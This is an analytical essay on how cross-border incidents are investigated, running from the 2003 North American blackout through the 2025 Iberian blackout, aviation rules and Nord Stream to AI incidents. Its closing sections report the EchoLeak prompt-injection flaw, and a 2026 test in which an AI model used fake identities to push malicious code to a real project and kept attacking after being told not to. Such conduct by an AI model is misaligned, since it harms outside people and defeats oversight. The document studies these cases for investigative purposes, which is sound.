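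Russ Cooper, editor of the computer security mailing list NTBugtraq, had already read the same events differently in *DOE Releases Interim Report on Blackouts/Power Outages, Focus on Cyber Security* (Cooper, 2003), written two days after the Interim Report came out. FirstEnergy had told investigators that its remote terminals failed probably because data had queued up and overloaded their buffers. Cooper found this plausible, since the alarm program had already crashed and a terminal might not cope when its host stopped accepting data. He also noted that nothing else in the control system had failed until both servers were down. This was an informed guess, because he was working from the published report and had no access to the machines. His explanation fits what General Electric found, although the investigators never fully explained why the terminals failed.

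Schneier became more certain of his theory as the evidence for it got worse. In a 2003 essay, he said only that the computer failures looked to him like a worm. In *Did the Chinese PLA Attack the U.S. Power Grid?*, Schneier (2008) wrote without qualification that Blaster had caused them, although the bug had by then been public for four years. He reprinted part of the 2003 essay in the same piece.

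The idea was still circulating in 2011, when Eugene Kaspersky, who founded a Russian antivirus company, told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that he was "pretty sure" a virus had triggered the blackout. A virus cannot have triggered it if the first lines failed because of trees. Scientific American's *Expert* objected that he had blurred an important distinction. Stuxnet, which was used against Iranian centrifuges, was apparently designed to disrupt a particular industrial control system, while other viruses cause so much general disorder that they may disrupt industry by accident.

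An anonymous commenter on Schneier's blog (2011) made a better case against the official finding. The commenter pointed to the gap in the group's definition of a malicious event and to the group's reliance on testimony and second-hand documents, including a study of Blaster whose results depended on the assumptions in its model. These are fair criticisms of the search, but they do not support the theory that Blaster stopped the alarms, because the bug explains the alarm failure much better.

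They do apply to Seifert's more modest claim that the worm had delayed data on its way to the control rooms. According to *Blaster worm linked to severity of blackout*, the data concerned controlling power flows and balancing load, and utilities sent it over public telecommunications networks. Router logs might have shown how late the data arrived and at which companies, so the group left this question open when it decided not to examine them.

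### The claim about the Chinese army

In May 2008 the American magazine *National Journal* reported that Chinese hackers might have caused the blackout. Its main source for this claim was Tim Bennett, a former president of the Cyber Security Industry Alliance, a trade group. Bennett said US intelligence officials had told him that in 2003 China's People's Liberation Army had gained access to a network controlling electric power systems in the Northeast. The officials had supposedly traced the intrusion to the army "with confidence" through forensic analysis, and believed it might have set off the blackout.

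Schneier called the story nonsense and quoted a reply from *Wired*, which joked that China must have "arranged for trees to grow up into exactly the right power lines". The tree contacts rule out the idea that hackers started the blackout, but not quite the idea that they contributed to it, since an intruder could have disabled the alarms. The bug is better evidence against that possibility because it explains the alarm failure without an intruder.

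Others objected to the sourcing. Cato Institute's *Cyber Alarm* left the technical rebuttal to Schneier and *Wired*, but said anyone could see the sourcing was dodgy. Bennett did not provide the analysis he cited, and readers had only his word for what unnamed officials had told him about it. A reader of Schneier's blog noticed that the magazine also gave conflicting explanations for a more recent blackout in Florida. One source blamed a Chinese hacker who had made a mistake while mapping a utility's computers, while Bennett suggested the blackout was a show of force to deter the United States from defending Taiwan.

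Poulsen (2008) reported in *Wired* that Paul Kurtz, a security consultant who had worked at the White House during the blackout, had also said on public radio that there was no truth in the claim. Kurtz was well placed to have heard of such a discovery, though he might not have known about every intelligence investigation.

Bennett claimed that the Chinese army had broken into a power network and that this might have caused the blackout. The engineers' evidence contradicts the second claim. The first could be true even so, since the security group had found companies with loosely controlled access to their systems. But the group had not examined the firewall or intrusion-detection logs, so it had no direct evidence to answer him.

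## Was the arrangement kept, and how do other cross-border inquiries work?

The United States and Canada did not keep the arrangement. They dissolved the Task Force in 2006 without agreeing on how to set up another. They did keep two things it had asked for, binding reliability rules and a joint group to oversee NERC, which writes the rules. When a blackout spread into Mexico in 2011, FERC and NERC investigated it without a Mexican partner agency. Europe's grid operators and the world's civil aviation authorities do have standing frameworks. These set out in advance who investigates, but they are less good at getting evidence from companies and governments, and they leave most of the work of finding who was at fault to others.

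### What lasted

The Task Force's first recommendation, for mandatory reliability standards, became American law when Bush signed the Energy Policy Act on 8 August 2005. Under the Act, FERC certifies one organisation to write standards for the grid and approves or sends back each standard the organisation proposes. Violators face fines of up to $1 million a day. FERC certified NERC, the only applicant, in July 2006 and made the first 83 standards mandatory from June 2007. Until then FERC relied on a stopgap. In April 2004, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006), it declared that the "good utility practice" its tariffs already required included following NERC's standards.

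Congress could not legislate for Canadian utilities. By 2006 NERC's standards were already mandatory in Ontario, Alberta and New Brunswick, while Quebec and Manitoba were preparing legislation and Saskatchewan still needed it. Canadian authorities planned to recognise NERC as a standard-setting body without certifying it. So one organisation writes the rules for the shared grid, and each jurisdiction enforces them on its own territory. Neither country had to give up legal authority, which probably helps explain why this part of the arrangement survived.

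The joint oversight group began work in 2004. *The August 14, 2003 Blackout One Year Later* (U.S. Department of Energy and Natural Resources Canada, 2004) described it as a standing body that would be needed indefinitely, and listed Homeland Security and Canada's public-safety department among its members. The agencies signed its terms of reference on 30 June 2005. The group wrote principles for a reliability organisation that could operate in both countries, and FERC and NERC adopted them. But it dealt with policy, and its duties did not include investigating outages.

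Computer security rules also went from temporary to binding. NERC extended its temporary standard of August 2003 for two years while it drafted a successor, and in January 2008 FERC approved eight permanent standards. Among other things, these required companies to log security events on their most important computers and keep the logs for 90 days. Investigators of a future blackout would have a better chance of finding the kind of record the Security Working Group had lacked, but they would have to request it quickly, or someone would have to order the companies to keep it.

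The repairs in Ohio were mostly finished by the summer of 2004. On 1 May, FirstEnergy replaced the control system whose alarms had failed. The Task Force had wanted FirstEnergy to be able to cut off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron within ten minutes. Cutting that much demand would have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy and the Midwest Independent System Operator also wrote procedures to stop their computer staff from changing monitoring tools without telling the operators.

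Recommendations for independent scrutiny were followed less closely. The Task Force had asked the two energy departments to commission an independent study of how competition affected reliability. The departments instead invited papers from industry leaders and experts, held a workshop in each country in September 2005, and recorded the recommendation as fully implemented. The Task Force had also wanted outside experts to review how best to structure an international reliability organisation. The oversight group looked at studies from the late 1990s and decided no new review was necessary.

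### Recommendations 11 and 14

Recommendation 14 was the Task Force's attempt to spare its successors the improvisation of August 2003. It asked the American, Canadian and Mexican governments to prepare an agreement, in consultation with NERC, on how to investigate future blackouts. As the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force set it out, the agreement would cover:

- the criteria for starting an investigation
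- the membership of a task force, which should be international if the event had international consequences
- coordination with states, provinces and NERC
- which agencies would order companies to preserve records, send in data by a deadline and make control-room staff available for interview
- the confidentiality of data
- the kinds of expertise that investigators were likely to need.

Naming agencies to issue orders could have dealt with the inquiry's lack of legal powers in Canada, if the Canadian agency had such powers itself. The list did not mention sabotage, police or intelligence services. Even the people who had just run a joint security investigation did not propose a permanent place for one, except perhaps under "expertise".

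In Recommendation 11, the Task Force asked FERC and the Canadian authorities to require generators, owners of power lines and others to collect and report the data a future inquiry might need. Nobody had collected some of the data needed to explain the 2003 blackout, and companies had reported other data in incompatible formats.

The 2006 implementation report dealt with the two recommendations together, and most of the progress it described was NERC's. The Energy Department had reviewed the 2003 investigation to work out which data future investigations would need. NERC's board then approved a plan to collect certain time-synchronised data routinely and keep it for a minimum period, much as a flight recorder does. Two standards on recording equipment were out for review, and a third was due in 2007. The board had also adopted its own procedures for investigating blackouts in May 2005.

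The governments had much less in place. Natural Resources Canada had drafted an emergency plan for energy shortages and major power failures, which it thought would be a good basis for supporting the framework. On the agreement itself, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reasoned that very few incidents would warrant government involvement. NERC would investigate most incidents and report its findings to the governments. If something larger happened, the President, the Prime Minister or both could decide to involve their governments, and officials could consult the Energy Department's review for examples of what to do in the first few days. The plan no longer included Mexico.

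This was a sensible way to handle a fallen line or a faulty relay, which engineers understand better than ministers do. It works much less well for a suspected attack, because NERC has no access to secret intelligence and cannot search a suspect's house. In the first hours, nobody may know whether the cause was a fault or an attack. Leaving the decision to the two leaders worked in 2003, when they ordered an inquiry within a day, but neither had much to fear from the result. A government that expected to be embarrassed could decline, and the other would have no rule to invoke.

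The three governments do not appear to have made such an agreement since. The United States and Canada published a joint strategy for grid security in December 2016, which set common goals for protecting the system and restoring power but did not create a standing inquiry.

### The 2011 outage that reached Mexico

The first real test came on 8 September 2011, when a 500,000-volt line in Arizona disconnected. Eleven minutes later, about 2.7 million customers had no power in Arizona, southern California and the Mexican state of Baja California, and about 1.1 million of them were Mexican. Each customer is one electricity meter, and FERC (2015) later put the number of people affected at more than five million. Because the outage had international consequences, Recommendation 14 called for an international investigating body.

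The arrangement was not kept. The day after the September 2011 outage, FERC and NERC announced a joint inquiry, which they staffed mainly with their own people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department sent liaisons, according to FERC's *Staff Report on the Arizona-Southern California Outages on September 8, 2011* (2012). Mexico's state-owned utility, the Comisión Federal de Electricidad, took part as a source of evidence. In a footnote to their report, FERC and NERC (2012) said they were "particularly grateful" for its willingness to share data, which they had no power to demand. Canadian companies had been in much the same position in 2003, but Canada had half the seats on the Task Force.

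The inquiry still worked well as an engineering investigation. Investigators sent about 500 data requests, received more than 20 gigabytes of data, took sworn testimony and published their report within eight months. The American grid companies had learned less from 2003 than one might hope. Operators were again running a system that could not withstand the loss of one line, partly because their studies and computer models left out conditions on neighbouring networks. FERC and NERC compared the two blackouts in an appendix and found poor planning and poor awareness of current conditions in both.

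Putting events in order was easier than in 2003 because companies in the western grid had installed phasor measurement units, which record grid conditions 30 times a second with satellite-synchronised timestamps. Recommendation 11 was meant to secure this sort of evidence, but the companies had installed the units under a voluntary regional programme, so little of the improvement was due to the recommendation.

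None of the inquiry's eight teams was assigned to look for an attacker. That was defensible, because the line had disconnected while a technician was switching equipment at a substation, and his employer said so almost at once. But an innocent trigger did not rule out interference with the tools that operators relied on afterwards. Such interference had been the important question in 2003, and in 2011 some of those tools were again inadequate or not working. FERC and NERC found ordinary reasons for this, such as incomplete models, and a security team would very probably have found nothing more. Still, the decision not to have one was based on the circumstances of that day, as no rule determined when an inquiry should look for an attacker.

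The 2005 Act made the biggest difference after the report came out. The inquiry left the question of whether anyone had broken the rules to a separate enforcement investigation, which ended in six settlements. In the last one, in May 2015, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council agreed to a $16 million civil penalty. Its reliability coordinators had issued no instructions during the eleven minutes. Nobody could have fined FirstEnergy under the voluntary rules of 2003. The prospect of a fine gives companies a reason to follow the rules, but also to be careful about what they tell investigators.

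### Spain and Portugal, 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and a small part of France near the Spanish border had a very brief disturbance. Two official inquiries followed, one European and one Spanish. Together they examined the same subjects as the Task Force's electrical and security groups, but they were separate bodies that answered to different authorities.

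The European inquiry had what Recommendation 14 had asked for. European Union rules classify grid incidents by severity. They require an expert panel for a blackout, the most severe class, and govern who sits on it. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, set up the panel on 12 May. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), it had 49 members from grid operators, regional coordination centres, national regulators and the EU's agency for energy regulators. Its leaders, Klaus Kaschnitz of Austria and Richárd Balog of Hungary, came from operators that the blackout had not directly affected. The Spanish and Portuguese operators had members on the panel but did not lead it. TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that the same classification also triggered an investigation by the regional coordination centres.

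Choosing unaffected leaders directly addresses the complaint critics made in 2003, when NERC helped investigate a failure of its own rules. It does not fully resolve the complaint, because grid operators still investigated a grid operator, although regulators from a dozen countries joined them.

The panel had standing rules but still took longer than the Task Force, which started from nothing. The panel took two weeks to form, published its account of the facts on 3 October 2025 and finished its final report on 20 March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout. The Task Force reported on the causes in just under fourteen weeks and finished all its work in less than eight months. The standing rules also didn't guarantee that the panel would get the evidence it needed. Its published correspondence includes letters requesting data from the Spanish ministry responsible for energy and from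 Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator.

In its final report the panel concluded that the blackout had no single cause. It resulted from a chain reaction of a kind that Europe had not seen before, driven by voltage that was too high. Generators disconnect to protect themselves if the voltage rises too far. Many of those that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, which holds the voltage down, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to disconnect. The slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) give the three main early losses:

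| Time | Generation lost | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts | Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts | Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts | Five provinces, including Segovia and Seville |

Four seconds later, the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Several weaknesses had let the voltage rise too high. Many solar and wind plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, conventional power stations did less to control the voltage than expected, and staff had to manually switch some of the equipment that lowers it. Spain also allowed up to 435,000 volts on lines where Portugal's limit was 420,000, so the voltage could rise only a little further before generators began to disconnect.

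The panel was a technical body without police or intelligence members, and it left questions of liability to national authorities. In October 2025 Damian Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, said nothing in the panel's findings had indicated a cyberattack (Insurance Journal, 2025). However, the panel had not looked for evidence of an intruder.

### How Spain looked for a cyberattack

Spain had begun that search much earlier. On 30 April, two days after the blackout, its National Security Council ordered an investigation by a committee of ministers' officials, security chiefs and energy experts. Sara Aagesen, the minister responsible for energy, chaired it. At its first meeting the committee set up one working group on the operation of the grid and another on cybersecurity, a division similar to the 2003 task force's. The cybersecurity group included the commander of the armed forces' cyber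 command, two officials from the intelligence service's cryptology centre and the head of the national centre for protecting infrastructure. The official in charge of energy planning attended on behalf of the grid group, so that each group knew what the other was finding.

The committee agreed on its report on 16 June, seven weeks after the blackout, and Aagesen presented it to the cabinet the next day (Spanish government, *Council of Ministers*, 2025). The Spanish government published a public version, *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*, and an unofficial English translation, *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025), which describes the cybersecurity group's methods in detail.

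The group began with Red Eléctrica, then moved on to the control centres of other companies and finally to the power stations that depended on them. Six rapid-reaction teams visited sites, looked at screens with company staff and collected about 133 gigabytes of information. They examined firewalls, remote-access systems, malware protection, traffic monitors and activity logs. The group also checked more than 1,000 of the sector's public internet addresses against databases of known threats, studied earlier attacks on other countries' grids to learn what traces to expect, and watched forums where hackers claim responsibility or sell stolen data.

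The investigators read the evidence in order of priority, starting with the fifteen minutes before 12:33, followed by the rest of that day, then 27 April, then earlier days up to a limit of one week. Among other things, they looked for unauthorised logins and commands, malicious code and unexplained system failures.

| | Security Working Group, 2003–04 | Spanish cybersecurity group, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
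| Countries taking part | United States and Canada | Spain |
| Where it looked | Seven American organisations | Spain's grid operator, control centres and power stations |
| Main evidence on computers | Interviews and other people's documents | Logs, network equipment, site visits and interviews |
| First published finding | After just under fourteen weeks | After seven weeks |
| Wording | No evidence that malicious actors caused or contributed to the outage | No sign, in the organisations examined, of a cyberattack or cyber incident that could have caused it |

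The Spanish finding is the stronger of the two because the investigators looked in the places where an intruder would have left traces. The Spanish government also worded its conclusion more carefully, stating the limits of the search in the conclusion itself. The finding is more credible, too, because it went against political interest. A cyberattack would have been a convenient explanation for the ministry that oversaw the grid, and for Red Eléctrica, whose parent company is one-fifth state-owned. The committee instead reported that the system had lacked enough voltage control and that the operator had not replaced a power station in the south that dropped out the evening before.

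The evidence still had gaps. Attackers sometimes enter a network months before they do any damage, so a search that went back one week could have missed the break-in, though probably not the commands that caused a blackout at 12:33. Some companies did not store their logs centrally or did not collect all the logs the investigators wanted, and finding nothing in an incomplete log means little. The group also found weak authentication at some organisations, and office networks that were not properly separated from control systems. The Security Working Group had found similarly weak access controls two decades earlier.

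The committee searched only in Spain, although the blackout also affected Portugal. It included no Portuguese agency. This mattered less than it might have, because the European panel found that no generators in Portugal disconnected until 12:33:18, when the chain reaction in Spain was already under way. The committee would have had more difficulty investigating an attack that began in both countries at once.

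Like the Canadian half of the 2003 inquiry, the Spanish committee depended on voluntary cooperation. It sent out 111 letters containing 770 requests. The companies answered most of them, but their answers slowed over time and some never came. The committee could also propose that other authorities open proceedings against a company, which gave companies reason to consult their lawyers before answering. When it asked 67 companies for permission to publish their information, one agreed outright, six refused, three wanted to approve the text beforehand and 57 gave no express permission. The published report therefore has blanks in place of some plants and companies.

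Red Eléctrica published its own account in the same week as the government's, and the European panel announced that it would review both. Having more than one inquiry was an advantage because the government and the operator each had an interest in where the blame fell, and the panel, led by an Austrian and a Hungarian, could check their accounts of the electrical failure. No international body checked the finding on cyberattack in the same way.

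### Air accidents and the rules made in advance

Civil aviation has the most developed framework of this kind, and people have suggested it as a model for AI incidents too. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency, sets out the rules. The country where an aircraft crashes must investigate or hand the job to another country. If the aircraft comes down in international waters, the country that registered it is responsible.

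Other countries have a right to take part if the aircraft was registered, designed or built there, or if its operator is based there. Each may appoint an accredited representative, who can examine the wreckage, see the evidence, suggest questions for witnesses and comment on the draft report. If an American-built aircraft crashes in Indonesia, for example, American investigators can take part without having to negotiate access. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The investigators should publish a final report within a year if they can.

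Annex 13 also has one short rule on malice. If investigators suspect what the annex calls unlawful interference, such as a bomb or a hijacking, the person in charge must immediately make sure that the aviation security authorities of the countries concerned are told. The safety investigation can continue, but others are responsible for finding the culprit.

The loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, which killed 298 people, shows how this division can work. Ukraine handed the safety investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens. In October 2015 the Dutch Safety Board concluded that a Buk missile had brought the aircraft down, but did not say who had fired it. A joint team of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine investigated that question separately. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted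 three men, tried in their absence, of murder. Russia rejected the findings of both inquiries. Although the rules settled who was entitled to investigate, they did not guarantee safe access to the evidence, and fighting around the crash site kept the Dutch from starting to recover the wreckage until November 2014.

Countries can also disagree about the cause of an accident when their roles are settled. When EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic off Massachusetts in 1999, killing 217 people, Egypt was responsible for the investigation because it had registered the aircraft, and it handed the work to the US National Transportation Safety Board. The board concluded in 2002 that the relief first officer's movements of the controls had caused the crash, but it could not determine why he had made them. The Egyptian authorities rejected this and blamed a possible mechanical fault. Both countries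 had seen the same recordings and wreckage, but they disagreed because the board's conclusion implied that an Egyptian pilot had killed everyone on board, while Egypt's explanation pointed towards an American manufacturer.

### Nord Stream

No framework existed for investigating the damage to the Nord Stream pipelines, and there was little doubt that it was malicious. On 26 September 2022, explosions broke three of the four pipes built to carry Russian gas to Germany under the Baltic Sea. The damage was in the economic zones of Denmark and Sweden, outside any country's territorial waters. Denmark, Sweden and Germany each opened an investigation.

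They exchanged some information but did not merge their inquiries. In October 2022 the Swedish prosecutor declined to join a formal joint team with the other two because some of Sweden's evidence was secret for national security reasons. All three were friendly neighbours with an interest in the answer. Two were NATO members, and Sweden was applying to join. But if a state was responsible, the best evidence might have come from naval surveillance or intercepted messages, and sharing it could have revealed how a country monitored the seabed.

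In March 2023, Russia asked the UN Security Council for an international inquiry. Only three of the fifteen members voted for it, and the rest abstained. Many governments saw Russia as a possible suspect, so they were unlikely to trust an inquiry it had proposed.

Sweden closed its investigation in February 2024 after concluding that it had no jurisdiction, and gave its material to Germany. Denmark closed its own later that month, after concluding that the explosions were deliberate sabotage but that there were insufficient grounds for a criminal case in Denmark. Only Germany continued, and in June 2024 it obtained a warrant for a Ukrainian diver living in Poland. He left for Ukraine before the Polish police could arrest him, and Polish prosecutors said that Germany had not entered his name in the register of wanted people.

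The Task Force never faced this difficulty because it never had a suspect. American and Canadian officials could share what they knew about whether anyone had attacked the grid, and they concluded that no one had. If they had found signs that a foreign military had broken into FirstEnergy's computers, the intelligence agencies on the Security Working Group might have become as guarded as the Swedish prosecutor, and the engineers would probably have lost access to some of the evidence.

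Germany's neighbours remained divided even after a suspect was named. Poland arrested the diver in September 2025 after he had returned, but the following month a Warsaw court refused to extradite him. The judge reasoned that if Ukraine had blown up the pipelines, it had done so as an act of war against an aggressor, which was not a crime. Italy had arrested another Ukrainian suspect on a German warrant that August and handed him over in November.

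## What does a cross-border AI incident demand of investigators?

Investigators of a cross-border AI incident have to consider whether an AI model acted harmfully without anyone ordering it to, a possibility the Task Force never faced. To tell this apart from a fault or an attack, they need records of what the model read, wrote and did, and often access to the model itself. Companies hold much of this evidence, and they may be in another country. As of December 2026, several laws require companies to report serious incidents, but no standing body can run a joint investigation for, say, Britain and the United States.

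### Four kinds of cause

Many recent incidents involve AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. When an agent does harm, there are four broad possibilities:

- Malfunction: part of the system does not work as its makers intended. An agent that writes software might leave a bug in place because faulty code hides some of the error messages from it.
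- Misuse: a person uses a working system to do harm, for example to spy on another government.
- Tampering: an outsider changes what somebody else's system does.
- Unordered conduct: the system works, nobody has interfered with it or asked for harm, and it does harm in the course of its task.

Tampering can be as simple as sending an e-mail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An e-mail containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, even if the user did nothing. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it.

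Conduct by an AI agent that no person ordered fits neither "accident" nor "attack". Unlike a tree that touches a power line or a bug in an alarm program, an agent may take dozens of steps towards a result, change its approach when one fails, and deceive people who get in the way. To the victim this looks like an attack, but no person wanted the harm. An investigation by engineers and police might find neither a broken part nor a suspect. An agent that disrupted a grid while trying to finish some other task would also fall outside the Security Working Group's definition of a malicious cyber event, as does a worm that disrupts a utility by accident.

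Some classification schemes can accommodate such a case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes one from the MIT AI Risk Repository that records separately whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and when it arose. An investigator could therefore record an intentional act by an AI without implying a human attacker. The label would describe a pattern of behaviour but not explain it.

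Real incidents also mix the four kinds. In EchoLeak, the attacker's e-mail was tampering, but Copilot's software also failed to filter it out. The underlying model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or may have distinguished them and complied anyway. Ezell and his co-authors could not tell which from public information. An investigator has to work out how much each cause contributed, which requires records that companies rarely publish.

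### The evidence and who holds it

Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes, much as investigators did in the root cause analysis of the Ohio failure. They sort the causes into three groups, two of which are system factors and contextual factors. System factors come from how developers built the agent, and include the training data, the human feedback used in training, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as a vaguely worded task, too many permissions, or a web page with malicious text.

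The third group, cognitive errors, is closest to the harm. An agent may overlook or misunderstand information, choose a bad course of action, or carry out a good one badly. The term refers to visible flaws in what an agent writes or does, and does not imply that agents think as people do.

Investigators need three types of evidence to check these possibilities. The last column of the table applies them to a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026 on a model made by the American company Anthropic.

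| Evidence | What it includes | Who usually holds it | Who held it in the July 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, outside material the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and their times | The developer, or the organisation running the agent | The institute, in Britain |
| System documentation and access | Training data and methods, records of changes, the surrounding code, the model itself | The developer | Anthropic, in the United States, for the model and its training; the institute for its test software |
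| Information on tools | What the tools allowed, what the agent did with them, errors and account records | The developer, the user and the companies that run the tools | The institute for its test network; GitHub, in the United States, for its own site |

The user's instructions can reveal misuse, the outside material can reveal tampering, and change records can show that a recent update introduced a fault. No single type of evidence is enough, since a log of harmful actions does not show whether training made those actions likely.

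AI companies may not keep logs for long. In 2025 Anthropic kept its business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also let approved customers arrange to have nothing stored.

Thirty days can be far too short. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models got into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, after assembling more transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. A wider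 search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Those were test records, which Anthropic had kept. If a customer's agent had done the same in January and nobody had noticed, the default rule would have deleted the logs months before August. The case also shows one benefit of outside investigators, since the company came across the missing incident while preparing evidence for them.

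A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, can reveal a false assumption or an explicit plan. It is also sensitive information, and Ezell and his co-authors warn that it does not always reflect the process that produced the action. Investigators can partly work around this unreliability by rerunning the model under changed conditions, which was impossible with FirstEnergy's operators in 2003. For the rerun, investigators need the same version of the model, with the same settings and surrounding code, which usually only the developer can provide.

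### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within Britain's science and technology department, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was running hacking challenges, in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

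In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. A human reviewer spotted the code and rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided.

The first sign of trouble came on the morning of 28 July, when security staff saw data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. This could have meant an intruder or a dishonest employee. The team running the test started reading the agent's records within minutes and found the malicious code change. The institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned activity had gone unnoticed since 25 July because nobody had set up live monitoring of the test.

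Some of the instructions also wrongly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 attacked the prohibited route in seven of the ten runs with those instructions. But the error cannot fully explain what happened, because the model also went beyond the test's scope in some runs with correct instructions.

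The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and, as a trusted tester, had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders because it assumed trained models would not need that instruction. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts. So outside material did influence some runs, but it came from another agent in the same test.

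None of this was misuse, because the institute's staff had asked for a solution to a simulated challenge, not an attack on a stranger.

### What replaying the scenario showed

The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October 2026. The institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on the most serious run and then tested how widespread such behaviour was. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined that run in depth and also looked at the eight others in which Mythos 5 had exceeded the test's scope. The two organisations agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones.

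The institute started its replay just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically condenses the earlier work into a summary, which the model then relies on. The investigators removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue. A simulator without internet access supplied the outside world's responses, so the model could not reach anyone.

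With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 attempts. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate after the explicit instruction is about 3% to 31%, assuming the attempts were independent. The count included preparations for an attack as well as completed attempts. The result was still worrying, because the summary could hardly have been clearer.

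The investigators separately asked Mythos 5 about the situation. Once it had about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm real people and was outside the test's scope. Yet it kept attacking when it resumed the task. Missing information had held back FirstEnergy's operators, but it is a poor explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour, because supplying the information did not stop the attacks.

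Five of the six other models in this comparison, including two of OpenAI's, showed a similar gap. But when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in just three models, all Anthropic's.

The replay also began after the model had planned its attack, so it cannot show how the same facts would have affected the model earlier. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of the October findings, attacks were less common when a model recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun.

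Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. In 90% of its answers it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. The institute compiled 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to go ahead.

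Järviniemi and his co-authors then built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or less. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that the responses it was receiving were fabricated.

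### What each side concluded

The institute concluded that Mythos 5 had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its reasoning settled on whatever allowed it to finish the task. The institute suspected that training had rewarded task completion too strongly. The investigators called their evidence for this cause indirect because only Anthropic had detailed information about the training.

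Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, as Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. According to XenoSpectrum, the company considered it about as serious as an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 had put a malicious package in a public software library. Anthropic thought the model had strayed somewhat less from its task this time, because the model had tried the permitted methods first.

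Anthropic and the institute both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models did much better, but they differed on why. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed. The institute noted that the newer models were also more likely to recognise that their conduct was being tested, a possibility that came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. The institute's caution is better supported, because a model's good behaviour in a test it has recognised is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic could still be right, but a simulated test that the models can recognise will not settle the question.

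Both organisations were investigating events they had played a part in. The institute had designed the test, opened the internet connection and made the mistake in the instructions. Anthropic had trained the model and had a commercial reason to stress that later models were better. Both made admissions against their own interest. In August the institute had acknowledged that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, and that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable. But its October report covered only the model's alignment and left the security of the test to other work.

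The choice of category can favour one party. Forkast reported that Anthropic had at first described its own July incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than an alignment failure", which emphasised the software around the model. Anthropic's September assessment did examine the model's conduct. According to Järviniemi and his co-authors, it found, much as they had, that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated.

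The two October reports are not fully independent confirmation of each other, because the groups discussed their findings as they worked. The institute also used Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, to run its simulations and classify the results. It has been sharing the transcripts with METR for outside review, which could address some of these doubts.

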